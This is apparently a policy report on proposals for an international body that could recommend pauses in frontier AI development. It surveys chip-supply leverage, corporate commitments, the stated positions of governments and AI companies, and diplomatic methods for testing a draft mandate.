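Frontier developers depend on very few suppliers of advanced chips, as fishing fleets depended on ports. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan makes most of those chips, and the leading designer, Nvidia, is American. The Netherlands has signed the Paris Call, and Japan, which also makes important chip equipment, took part in the meeting that produced it. If these countries refused to supply a developer that rejected a pause, they could penalise it without entering its data centres.

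But the effect would be slow. Suppose a developer has 500,000 chips and receives 20,000 more each month. If suppliers stopped deliveries for a 90-day pause, the developer would end the period with 500,000 chips instead of 560,000, or about 11% fewer. It could continue its current training run throughout. Withholding the machines that make chips would take even longer to affect developers. Expiring chip licences could stop existing chips, but only once suppliers had built the licences into most of the hardware.

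The strategy would also require the US government's help, because American export rules cover many chips made abroad with American technology. The US government would be unlikely to use those rules against American companies on the advice of a council it distrusted. If it used them only against Chinese developers, the Chinese government would see the recommendation as part of the existing trade conflict.

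Supply restrictions encourage countries to find substitutes. After the American order against Anthropic, Macron said that France would spend more on its own AI industry, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). China has even more reason to make its own chips. The United States lost its influence over Japanese whaling once it had no more fishing rights to withhold, and chip suppliers could lose theirs in the same way. Suppliers should therefore restrict supply only for developers that refuse a well-supported recommendation.

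### Promises that companies make in advance

A developer can agree to follow certain recommendations before it knows which model they will concern. At that point it is not giving up a particular product, and it can ask its competitors to make the same promise. The contract might read: "The Developer shall stop the activities named in a recommendation for up to 14 days, provided that every other developer named in it has made the same commitment."

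Without such a contract, a promise may have few consequences. The Paris Call's developers agreed to prepare ways of interrupting their models, but Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement included no timetable or sanctions. By contrast, Anthropic followed a government order it disagreed with, taking its models offline even though it said in June that the security concern did not justify the American restrictions. Nobody knows whether it would have done the same for a recommendation.

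A promise can gain legal weight in several ways. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, which can include breaking a public promise. Large customers could write contracts that let them cancel if a company breaks its promise. Under the EU's AI Act, if a company under investigation offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the European Commission can make them binding. A promise to pause could therefore become enforceable in Europe, at least for models the Act covers.

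These promises would work best for short pauses by companies that already want a way to stop together. They would not bind a developer that refused to sign, and a signatory could cancel before an emergency, though a contract could require six months' notice to withdraw and forbid withdrawal during a review. The condition about other developers is another weakness, because one refusal would release everybody. Governments would then need to decide whether to restrict the refusing company's access to their markets or chip supplies.

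## What governments and AI companies have said they would accept

By the end of 2026, most of the important parties had spoken publicly about international oversight of AI. Their statements are hard to interpret, because it is easy to support the idea of a body that might be very hard to obey. For example, a chief executive can say he wants the world to be able to slow AI development without promising to stop his own company's next training run, and a president who rejects global regulation may still want a direct line to Beijing.

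The letters in the table show how strong the evidence is:

- C, a formal commitment: a signed promise, a vote or a law, even if nobody can enforce it.
- S, an official statement: something that a leader or company has published or said in public.
- P, a press report: a journalist's account of a position.
- I, an inference from what the party has said or done on related matters.

A dash means that the party's main statements do not address the power.

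| Party | Fund verification research | Monitor | Set standards | Inspect | Convene states | Recommend a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Possible outside the UN (I) | Incident channel with China (C) | Against a global body (S) | Against opening up to China (S) | Talks with China (C) | Against (I) |
| China | — | Incident channel with the US (C) | For, through the UN (S) | Wary (I) | For, through the UN (S) | — |
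| European Commission and other signatories of the Call for Control | — | Shared incident reports (S) | For (S) | For a body that enables verification (S) | For, at capability thresholds (S) | — |
| France and the UK | — | Shared incident information (C) | Common evaluation framework (C) | By national authorities (C) | Will explore a mechanism for incidents (C) | — |
| Developing countries | Want money for their own capacity (S) | — | Want a say (S) | — | For, through the UN (S) | — |
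| OpenAI | For (S) | For incident reports (S) | For (C) | By assessors under US law (S) | For (S) | Wants a body that can slow development (S) |
| Anthropic | For (S) | For incident reports (S) | For (C) | By third-party evaluators (C) | Democracies first (S) | Wants the option, but opposes a general pause (S) |
| Google | — | — | — | Outside audits in the US (C) | — | Slower is safer, but not alone (P) |
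| Meta | — | — | — | Outside audits in the US (C) | — | Sees no need for a slowdown (P) |
| Nvidia | — | Optional location software (S) | — | Outside audits in the US (C) | — | — |
| xAI | — | — | — | Outside audits in the US (C) | — | Elon Musk favours slowing (P) |

### The United States

The United States opposed a global AI body throughout 2026. In February, the UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its scientific panel by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The same month, President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, told an AI summit in New Delhi that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI.

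The administration then took this position to the G20, the group of large economies that it chaired in 2026. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan to press members not to create new AI oversight bodies, at a series of meetings before the leaders' summit in Miami in December. Canada signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and safety. The G20 cannot compel anyone, but Stan points out that governments cite its agreed language when they regulate at home. Reluctant governments could therefore cite a G20 statement against new bodies.

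The private talks around the G20 summit in Miami may matter more than the summit itself. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported that the US government had removed much of the substance from the agenda and saw the summit largely as a setting for Trump to meet Xi Jinping.

Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November that AI was "almost completely good" but that its bad elements needed careful management, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. He said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", his abbreviation for super intelligence. He would probably see a recommendation to pause as an attempt to control and stifle AI, even though it is not regulation.

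The Trump administration seems to object much more to foreigners controlling AI than to Washington controlling it. In September, Axios reported Trump's view that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Three months earlier, his officials had ordered Anthropic to restrict two of its models.

Trump has also ruled out the openness that inspections would need. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, after meeting Xi in September, he said the United States was leading China by at least a year and was "not going to be putting on brakes", and that a leader in a race does not open up to its rival. But a longer lead also makes it easier to pause. If only American companies stopped for three months, they would lose a quarter of a 12-month lead, compared with nearly half of the seven-month lead that Finke estimated.

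The White House Accord on Super Intelligence shows what the administration accepts domestically. Trump called it "morally binding", though it has no legal force. In it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI accepted that an outsider may check their controls. This matters to negotiators because Google and Meta had not signed the Paris Call by 10 November. The six companies did not agree that the outsider could be foreign or could tell them to stop.

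The administration is more flexible when it deals with China directly. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the dialogue agreed in September was expected to continue when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television, after returning from the Shenzhen meeting, that the leaders had agreed there that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

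The agreement on military decisions extends one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. As Bessent describes it, the new agreement also covers other "major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). But it is a promise about using AI, not developing it, and military command systems are among the last places where a state would admit inspectors.

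A fund for verification research seems the easiest of the six powers for Washington to accept. A fund outside the UN would not regulate American companies or slow them down. Tools for tracking chips would also help enforce the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which Bessent said would continue. The difficulty would come when American and Chinese engineers had to test the tools together.

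### China

China has supported an international AI institution for longer than most Western governments. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it backed both a testing system based on levels of risk and discussions within the UN on creating such an institution. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai. China also voted for the members of the UN's scientific panel.

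Xi returned to the theme in the summer of 2026, calling for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, according to Daily Sabah. In Shenzhen that year, he told Trump that their countries should communicate and coordinate more to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, which cites the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts Xi's position with Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

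The contrast is real, but Xi was talking about control rather than speed, and a government can promise to keep AI under human control while its companies train larger and larger models. "Early warning" suggests that China might accept incident reports, and "emergency response" might even include a pause, but it is unclear from either phrase what foreigners could see in a Chinese data centre. The 2023 initiative also stresses respect for national sovereignty, which China could cite as a reason to refuse inspectors.

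American chip restrictions complicate any deal with China. China's Global AI Governance Initiative opposes the use of technological monopolies and coercive measures to disrupt the supply of AI, so China might demand more chips in return for accepting inspections. The United States would resist, because more chips would help China catch up. A deal without inspections would avoid this problem but give neither side a way to verify a pause.

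China may support the UN partly because it expects the UN to do little and because the position wins friends among developing countries. But its support is on record, which gives negotiators a basis for asking it to accept the same duties it recommends to others. They have no such basis with a government that rejects the whole idea.

### The European Union, France and Britain

The European Union has gone furthest in binding AI companies by law, and the European Commission can fine developers that break the AI Act. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, signed the Norwegian and Finnish Call for Control, but the Commission has been less clear about accepting direction from an international body. Its technology chief said in October that the Act was enough to deal with rogue AI, so she may see an international body mainly as a way to bring other countries up to Europe's level.

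France did not sign the Call when it appeared, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Seven weeks later, President Macron launched the Paris Call. Under it, France is more firmly committed to sharing evaluation results than the Norwegian and Finnish group is, but less firmly committed to creating an institution.

Britain also stayed off the Call's first list of signatories and later signed the Paris text. It has more to lose from a recommended pause than most European countries, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and the pause might cover work done there. Britain takes over the G20 presidency after the Miami summit, so it will help decide whether the group discusses AI oversight in 2027.

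### Norway, Finland and their co-signatories

The leaders behind the Call for Control care more about getting an institution than about which organization it belongs to. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, prefers a body like the IAEA within the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. But he wants to keep other options open, so that nobody rejects the body merely because it belongs to the UN. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, would welcome the G7 or Britain's G20 presidency taking up the idea, because those groups are smaller and more focused.

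Other signatories give practical reasons. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that safeguards need international cooperation because the risks cross borders. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that the Call does not explicitly suggest a slowdown. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, went further in Shenzhen, calling the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" and saying it was past time to develop international frameworks.

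Most of these governments would give up little under the body they propose, because few of them host a frontier developer. Their signatures are better evidence of what they want from the United States and China than of what they would give up to get it. The Call does not commit anyone to provide money, staff or inspectors, or to close a market to a company that refuses a recommendation, and a promise to do any of these would be better evidence of their support.

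### Developing countries

Developing countries have asked mainly for capacity and a voice. More than 140 countries sponsored a Chinese resolution on building AI capacity, which the General Assembly adopted in July 2024. The Call to Action from the Bridgetown summit asks for more investment in the Global South. Kenya and South Africa signed the Norwegian and Finnish Call, whose signatories say stronger oversight should not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits.

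Few of these countries have said whether they would support a pause, and their interests differ. A country that fears AI-driven cyberattacks but has no AI laboratories loses little if frontier development stops, while one that hopes to use better models in its schools and clinics would have to wait longer for them. A mandate that paired a pause with continued access to existing models would suit both kinds of country.

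Contributions would not be a serious obstacle for the governments that pay the least toward the UN's regular budget. Each pays 0.001% of that budget, and at the same rate would owe $450 a year toward the states' $45 million share of the illustrative verification fund. Training regulators and filing reports would cost more, so these governments would probably want help with both before accepting any duty to report.

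They would also lose influence if the work moved from the UN to a smaller group, as Støre suggests it might. Trump announced in November 2025 that the United States would not invite South Africa, a G20 member, to the Miami summit, and a country that the host can exclude has little reason to trust what the others decide.

### OpenAI

OpenAI has made the clearest corporate request for a body that could slow AI development. In June 2026, its chief executive and chief scientist proposed an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI projects and reduce catastrophic risk (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). *Built for broad benefit* says the organisation should make coordinated action possible, including "slowing frontier development when needed". It does not explain who would decide when slowing was needed, or whether a company could refuse.

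In the same post, Altman and Pachocki announced that OpenAI was building an automated AI researcher and might have AI systems doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. The Decoder found the post's two messages somewhat awkward together. Altman and Pachocki argue that safety research also needs AI systems that can test ideas and find mistakes. That is plausible, but the same system could design a more capable successor. If a recommendation stopped that use but allowed safety research, it would be hard to check whether a company was following it.

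Altman returned to the idea in July, after AI executives met world leaders at a G7 summit in France. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he pointed out that rival powers had governed dangerous technologies together before. The outlet treated enforcement as the open question, because outsiders can see much less of a training run than of an aircraft or an enrichment plant. OpenAI has taken one step towards solving this by endorsing the July employees' letter on verification tools.

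By September OpenAI had changed its wording. Its chief global affairs officer promised in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that the company would advocate "compatible international approaches" to measuring capabilities and deciding when development should slow or stop. Each country could adopt a compatible approach through its own regulator, without an international organisation. OpenAI may still want such an organisation, but Lehane does not ask for one in the paper.

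Lehane asks for much firmer rules inside the United States. He wants Congress to make safety requirements mandatory for the few frontier laboratories, including testing, independent assessment and incident reports. He prefers that independent assessments take place under federal law, partly because the assessors would need access to highly sensitive information. OpenAI would presumably object more strongly to assessors sent by an international body with Chinese members.

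Lehane writes that, under its existing safety framework, OpenAI will slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. The company has already paused some training and shelved a planned model. OpenAI made these decisions itself, however, and its commitment does not extend to stopping when an international council considers the risk unacceptable.

OpenAI's position may still change. In September, Lehane endorsed four California bills, some of which the company had earlier declined to support, and explained that a recent jump in capabilities had changed its view. Pachocki has gone further than the company. In an essay that month, he argued that neither the industry nor governments were ready for the risks of faster AI development, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* adds that Altman, the chief executive,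 called it an important post. His praise suggests that Pachocki's ideas have support at the top of the company, though it does not make the essay company policy.

### Anthropic

Anthropic announced a similar view a few days before OpenAI's June post. In *When AI builds itself*, it presented internal evidence that AI was speeding up its own development, and wrote that slowing down "would likely be a good thing" if it was possible. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* treated the two statements as part of a growing demand for a slowdown, but Anthropic only wanted the world to have the option to slow down.

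In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the rules he would accept. Qualified third parties would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a model's release if the risks were unacceptable. Amodei compares this to how regulators treat aircraft. He says future systems may be more like nuclear materials than aircraft and need stricter rules, but he does not want to write those rules yet.

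Blocking a release would not stop a company from training a model or using it internally. Amodei's later proposal for a waiting period would partly address this, but he would still give the power to an American agency.

Internationally, Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would coordinate their safety rules, share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries. Each country would retain "full authority over its own affairs", so the coalition could presumably recommend a pause but not order one. He hopes the whole world will eventually join, but expects the coalition to outcompete governments that stay repressive.

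This plan conflicts with including China in the body from the start. China objects to the kind of chip restrictions that Amodei wants to tighten, and a coalition without China could not confirm that Chinese developers had stopped. Amodei could reply that pressure would eventually bring China in, as nuclear export rules gave countries a reason to accept inspections. But those rules worked best on countries that needed foreign suppliers, and China is trying to replace its foreign chip suppliers with domestic ones.

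In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on pace, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Both companies might therefore accept an international body's observers on site, if they passed the same security checks as the evaluators. Coordination on pace depends on competitors, and global cooperation depends on governments, so supporting them has required little of Anthropic so far.

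Anthropic's conduct suggests it would accept a short, narrow pause. It obeyed the American order in June, and in November it adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed a large training run. The company probably would not follow a recommendation to pause all frontier development, at least while Chinese developers continued, because Amodei opposes a general pause.

### Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI

Google has said less than OpenAI or Anthropic about an international body. In early 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, suggested an international research centre for the most advanced AI, with an institution like the IAEA to monitor unsafe projects. According to Semafor, he said in 2026 that a slower pace would be safer but that his company could not slow down alone. These were his own remarks, and Google had not signed the Paris Call by 10 November.

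Meta is the most openly sceptical of the four. In September, ETV Bharat reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. The delay supports his claim that a company can act alone, but it does not show that every company would, or that Meta would wait if a competitor were about to overtake it.

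Nvidia sells chips to most frontier developers, so a long pause could hurt its sales. In August 2025, its chief security officer wrote that its chips should not contain "kill switches" or hidden access for governments. This conflicts with the proposals for chips that stop working without a fresh licence. Nvidia has since developed location software that data centre operators can choose to use, so it might accept a registry more easily than remote control. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November, and his successor may take a different view.

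xAI's founder, Elon Musk, supported Amodei's call to slow down in September. He had also signed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, and announced xAI about four months later. Musk may have concluded that the pause would not happen and that he could do more good by competing. Whatever his reasons, his support for a pause in 2023 did not predict what he would do.

### Whether the companies mean it

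Semafor pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public when they called for the option of a slowdown. A warning that a product may be too powerful can also advertise it. Gizmodo mentioned another concern, that the companies' duties to shareholders will outweigh safety once they are public.

The companies' warnings may be sincere even though they are preparing to sell shares. A call for limits could put off investors, who buy shares partly because they expect growth. Going public might even make an outside rule more attractive to the companies, since directors could defend a pause more easily if competitors had to stop too.

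Critics also suspect large companies of wanting rules that keep small rivals out. Lehane replies that frontier requirements should exempt start-ups, small developers and most open models, and that public rules would replace the private ones a few laboratories now write for themselves. The exemptions address the worry about paperwork, but if every company above a threshold stops at once, competitors just behind the leader cannot catch up. The Council would have to allow for this when choosing which training runs to cover.

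The companies' main defence is that none of them can slow down alone. A developer that wanted a joint slowdown would say this, but so could one that wanted to win the race. Actions that set a company back are better evidence of what it wants. OpenAI lost time through its pauses and Anthropic through its delay, though both also had their own security failures to fix. A signed promise to stop whenever named competitors also stopped would be more convincing than further essays.

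### Whether a UN body could act

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that the Call for Control addresses the wrong problem, because governments are losing control of companies rather than of a technology. He says a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He would instead use existing European law and anti-hacking laws, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions.

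Existing law would be faster where it applies. But many hacking laws require prosecutors to prove intent, which would be difficult if an AI agent broke into a system without instructions from anyone. The AI Act gives regulators little power over models that companies use only internally. National enforcement also doesn't assure one country that another has stopped. Governments can prosecute companies while negotiating a treaty, so Spielkamp's argument supports enforcing existing law now more strongly than it supports giving up on a treaty.

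Other critics object to the UN because they see it as slow, divided and distrusted in Washington. Stubb and Støre partly accept this criticism by offering to build the institution elsewhere. But a smaller group might not win over the United States, since American officials also opposed new oversight bodies in the G20.

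## Ways to test a draft mandate with the parties

A party that lets a mandate pass without objecting may not support it. In August 2025, the United States let the UN General Assembly create its scientific panel on AI without a vote. In February 2026, when the Assembly met to appoint the panel's members, the United States insisted on a recorded vote and called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN's account of the meeting.

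Public statements can mislead just as badly. A leader who talks about AI is addressing voters, investors and rivals at once, and usually asks for more than he expects to get. He rarely mentions the details that determine whether his government can sign, such as how many inspectors may enter a site. If he has refused something in public, he loses face by accepting it later. Positions also change with governments. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that the United States endorsed international AI principles in 2019, during Trump's first term, and led a UN resolution on AI in 2024 under President Biden. Trump's second administration then turned away from international institutions.

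A negotiator needs to find each party's reservation point, the worst package that the party would still prefer to no agreement. No party will volunteer it, because the other side would then offer nothing better. The table lists indirect ways to estimate it, ranging from private conversations that a government can deny to votes that it cannot easily take back.

| Method | Who uses it | Question to ask | A useful answer |
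|---|---|---|---|
| Private sounding | An envoy whom the party trusts | "Which part of this could your government never sign?" | A specific obstacle, and the name of the office that could remove it |
| Unofficial paper | A diplomat or a friendly government | "How would you change this wording?" | Edits to the text |
| Expert dialogue | Scientists and former officials | "Would this inspection method convince your engineers?" | A technical objection, and a test that would settle it |
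| Several packages at once | The lead negotiator | "Which of these do you like best, and which least?" | A ranking, with reasons |
| Single text | A mediator | "What is wrong with this draft?" | A criticism that explains what the party wants to protect |
| Bracketed alternatives | The chair of formal talks | "Which of these wordings do you support?" | A short list of open points, with the supporters of each |
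| Indicative vote | The chair, late in the talks | "Would you support, oppose or tolerate this?" | A count that shows whether an indispensable party objects |

### Private soundings and unofficial papers

In a private sounding, an envoy asks an official in confidence what the official's government could accept. A Norwegian envoy might ask someone in the White House whether the United States could accept a body that can recommend pauses but not order them. The envoy should also ask whether the official is passing on instructions, predicting a decision or giving a personal opinion, because all three can sound the same in an informal conversation.

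The United States and the Soviet Union had a serious misunderstanding in 1962 while negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. They disagreed about how often inspectors could visit the Soviet Union to investigate suspicious tremors. In December, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy that an American ambassador, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four visits a year would be enough. Kennedy replied that Dean remembered saying eight to ten. Khrushchev offered two or three, the Americans came down to seven, and neither side moved further. The treaty they signed in 1963 had no inspections and left underground tests legal. If both diplomats had checked a short written note of their conversation, they might have caught the mistake in time.

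An unofficial paper, which diplomats call a non-paper, puts the question in writing without committing anyone. It has no letterhead or signature, so the government that wrote it can disown it. It works best for testing exact words. A negotiator could send Washington and Beijing the same two versions of a clause, one letting a council recommend a pause "by a two-thirds majority" and the other "with the consent of the states concerned", and ask for corrections. The phrases an official replaces reveal more about their government's position than a promise to study the paper.

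Leaking a draft can do more harm than circulating it did good. During the Copenhagen climate summit in December 2009, the Guardian published a draft agreement that Denmark, the host, had shown to a small group of countries. Developing countries saw it as a plan made behind their backs, and many stopped trusting the Danish chair. A drafter can reduce this risk by giving every party the same text. If a leak shows that China and the United States were promised different things, both will feel cheated.

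### Unofficial dialogues among experts

In Track 2 talks, scientists and former officials can discuss questions that serving diplomats have no permission to raise. Official negotiations are called Track 1. Track 2 talks often follow the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it.

Several of these dialogues have dealt with AI. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run one on AI and national security since 2019. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, though neither government adopted this limit. It resembles one of the pause triggers in the illustrative clause, which suggests that experts in both countries might accept that trigger.

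Brookings also helps run the Forum for Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence, which mainly brings together officials and experts from the United States, the European Union and friendly countries. Before its dialogue on 23 July 2026, participants received a background guide, which Brookings published as *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). A shared guide saves participants from arguing about what has already happened, although whoever writes it also influences what they discuss. Drafters could use a forum like this to find out whether America's allies agree on a package, but they would need another way to find out what Beijing thinks.

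The main weakness of these dialogues is that the participants cannot commit their governments. In July 2024, Pouget and colleagues discussed the future UN panel at an expert workshop under the Chatham House rule. They recommended that the UN produce broad reports over several years, with governments deeply involved, and that a separate body led by scientists assess the most advanced systems every year. They warned that a purely scientific process inside the UN might have the drawbacks of both approaches. A year later, the General Assembly set up a panel of scientists to write an annual report, which governments have no role in approving. The workshop's paper had 24 authors and stated that not all of them agreed with every point, so a diplomat could not tell how many experts supported each idea.

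Participants also tend to favour cooperation already. An organiser can partly correct for this by asking each of them to write down the objection their government's toughest critic would make. The best sign of success afterwards is that an official asks for a copy of the draft.

### Several packages offered at once

If a negotiator offers one package, the other side can say no without explaining why. If he offers three, it has to choose, and its choice contains information. Suppose he offers these:

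- Package A has a verification fund and quarterly reports from developers.
- Package B adds inspections of declared data centres to A.
- Package C adds the power to recommend a 90-day pause to A.

If the United States ranks them A, C, B and China ranks them C, A, B, inspections are the bigger obstacle for both. China prefers a body with the pause power, while the United States would rather do without it. The negotiator could next offer C with a 14-day limit, to see whether the United States objects to any pause or only to a long one. The rankings show which power a party objects to because B and C each add only one power to A. If B had also doubled the members' contributions, the negotiator could not tell whether the parties ranked it last because of the inspections or the money.

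Parties can bluff. China might rank inspections last because it expects a concession in return for accepting them. The negotiator can test this by offering B again with something China wants, such as a seat for its engineers on the fund's review committee. If China drops its objection, it was probably holding out for a concession. If it still refuses after two or three such offers, the objection is probably sincere.

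The packages offered also influence the parties' answers. If every package with a pause says 90 days, the parties will soon treat 90 days as normal and argue over going slightly above or below it, which psychologists call anchoring. Including 14-day and 180-day versions in the first round would weaken this effect. The negotiator should also leave out any package his own side could not accept, because a party may choose it.

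### A single text, and Camp David

Under the single-text method, a mediator writes one draft that belongs to neither side, asks both to criticise it, and revises it until he cannot improve it further. The parties only have to say yes or no to the final draft, and do not have to make concessions along the way.

Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, promoted the method, and his book with William Ury, *Getting to Yes* (1981), describes its most famous use. In September 1978, President Jimmy Carter invited the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, and the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, to Camp David, his country retreat. Israel had occupied Egypt's Sinai peninsula since 1967. Sadat wanted all of it back, and Begin wanted to keep Israeli settlements and airfields there.

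Sadat opened with a very demanding paper. He privately gave Carter a list of concessions he was prepared to make later, so Carter knew from the start that Egypt would accept less than the paper demanded. Begin and Sadat argued so bitterly in their first meetings that Carter kept them apart for most of the remaining talks. His team wrote a draft, showed it to the Israelis on 10 September, changed it, and took it to the Egyptians the next day. Carter drafted the Sinai part himself and worked through it with two legal advisers, Aharon Barak of Israel and Osama el-Baz of Egypt. By Fisher and Ury's count, the Americans produced some 23 drafts in 13 days.

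The criticisms showed that Egypt cared most about sovereignty over Sinai, and Israel about keeping Egyptian tanks away from its border. The final text therefore returned all of Sinai to Egypt but limited the forces Egypt could station there. Begin also objected to a phrase from a UN resolution about the inadmissibility of acquiring territory by war. The drafters took it out of the main text, referred to the resolution "in all its parts", and attached the resolution as an annex. Begin said he could not personally agree to remove the Sinai settlements, but he let the Israeli parliament decide. It voted for removal later that month, by 84 to 19. Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in March 1979.

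The method hid some disagreements. No wording on Jerusalem satisfied both sides, so each stated its position in a separate letter. Carter also believed that Begin had promised to stop building settlements in the West Bank for as long as talks on Palestinian self-government lasted, but Begin said he had promised to stop for three months. After so many drafts, tired negotiators may agree to words that each side reads differently. A mediator can test for this by asking each side to describe what it would do on the first day after signing.

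An AI mediator could proceed in the same way. The exchange below is imaginary:

1. The first draft lets inspectors enter any declared data centre on 24 hours' notice. American officials object that inspectors might see military work.
2. The second draft exempts sites that do military work. Chinese officials object that the United States could call any site military.
3. The third draft lets each state exempt two sites, provided that it allows a monitor to record their electricity use. Both sides ask who would make the monitor.

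By the third draft, the mediator has learned that for now neither government objects to inspection of ordinary sites, and that the remaining dispute is about equipment.

Finding a mediator would be harder than it was at Camp David. Carter could offer Egypt and Israel money and weapons, and both needed American goodwill. No country has similar influence over the United States and China. Singapore, which signed the Call for Control and has good relations with both, could write the draft but could not reward either of them for accepting it. Whoever writes the first draft also has a lot of power, because a party that wants something left out of it, such as a pause clause, has to fight to add it.

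### Bracketed alternatives and indicative votes

In formal talks, a chair can put disputed words in square brackets, as in "The Council [may] [shall] meet [by consensus] [at the request of one-third of members]". The brackets show where governments disagree without forcing anyone to give way. But ten pairs of alternatives allow 1,024 different texts, and delegations often add brackets just to have something to trade away.

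In early 1996, the draft nuclear test ban treaty still had more than a thousand brackets marking disputed text. In May, the negotiations' chairman, the Dutch diplomat Jaap Ramaker, replaced it with a clean text. India rejected this text, partly because the treaty could not enter into force without Indian ratification, and blocked its adoption in Geneva. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September by 158 votes to three. The text was acceptable to nearly every state, but it did not win over India, whose consent the treaty needed and which still has not signed. Negotiators of an AI mandate could likewise produce a package that 190 states liked and the United States rejected.

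An indicative vote tests support without deciding anything. The UN Security Council uses such votes when choosing a Secretary-General. Its 15 members mark each candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". In later rounds the five permanent members use ballots of a different colour, so everyone can see whether a "discourage" vote came from a country with a veto. In the decisive poll of October 2016, António Guterres received 13 "encourage" votes and no "discourage" votes. A conference on an AI body could give differently coloured ballots to the states that host frontier developers and hold an indicative vote on each package in turn.

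The vote count does not show why delegations voted as they did, so the chair should ask each for a one-sentence reason with its vote. When the General Assembly appointed the AI panel in February 2026, Ukraine abstained, although it supported the panel, because it objected to one of the 40 experts, a Russian nominee whom it accused of close links with Russian state institutions. Delegations may also vote for a package because they expect someone else to block it, and results tend to leak, so the vote should come late.

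### How governments drafted the UN panel's mandate

The 2025 negotiations over the panel's mandate combined several of these methods, and the successive drafts are public. Costa Rica and Spain, which led the talks, consulted governments in January and February, then circulated the UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). Much like a non-paper, it collected ideas without necessarily proposing wording for a resolution. One idea was a committee to select the panel's members. The Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries that negotiates alongside China, replied on 14 March, in its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), that it "strongly rejects" such a committee.

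The "zero draft", the first full text, came five days later. The International Chamber of Commerce, which represents business, reproduced all 23 of the draft's operative paragraphs next to its comments in its response (ICC, 2025). The table compares those paragraphs with the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that governments adopted on 26 August.

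| Subject | Zero draft, 19 March | Adopted resolution, 26 August | Known requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Assess AI's capabilities, risks and impacts, and identify biases in models | Synthesise and analyse existing research on risks and impacts; no mention of capabilities or model biases | ICC wanted no new research; the G77 wanted a power to commission studies |
| Policy advice | No explicit limit | Reports must be "non-prescriptive" | Unclear |
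| Members | 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General and 40 advisers elected by the Assembly | 40 experts recommended by the Secretary-General and appointed by the Assembly | G77 wanted a plenary of governments and an elected bureau |
| Military AI | No exclusion in the operative paragraphs | Excluded | Unclear |
| Outcome of the Global Dialogue | A summary by the co-chairs | A summary, and later talks on "common understandings" | G77 wanted policy recommendations; ICC wanted no negotiated text |
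| Secretariat | A secretariat that draws on three named UN bodies | Support "within existing resources and mandates" | Unclear |
| Review | The panel and Dialogue "shall be reviewed" | Their continuation "may be considered and decided upon" | G77 saw no need for a high-level review |

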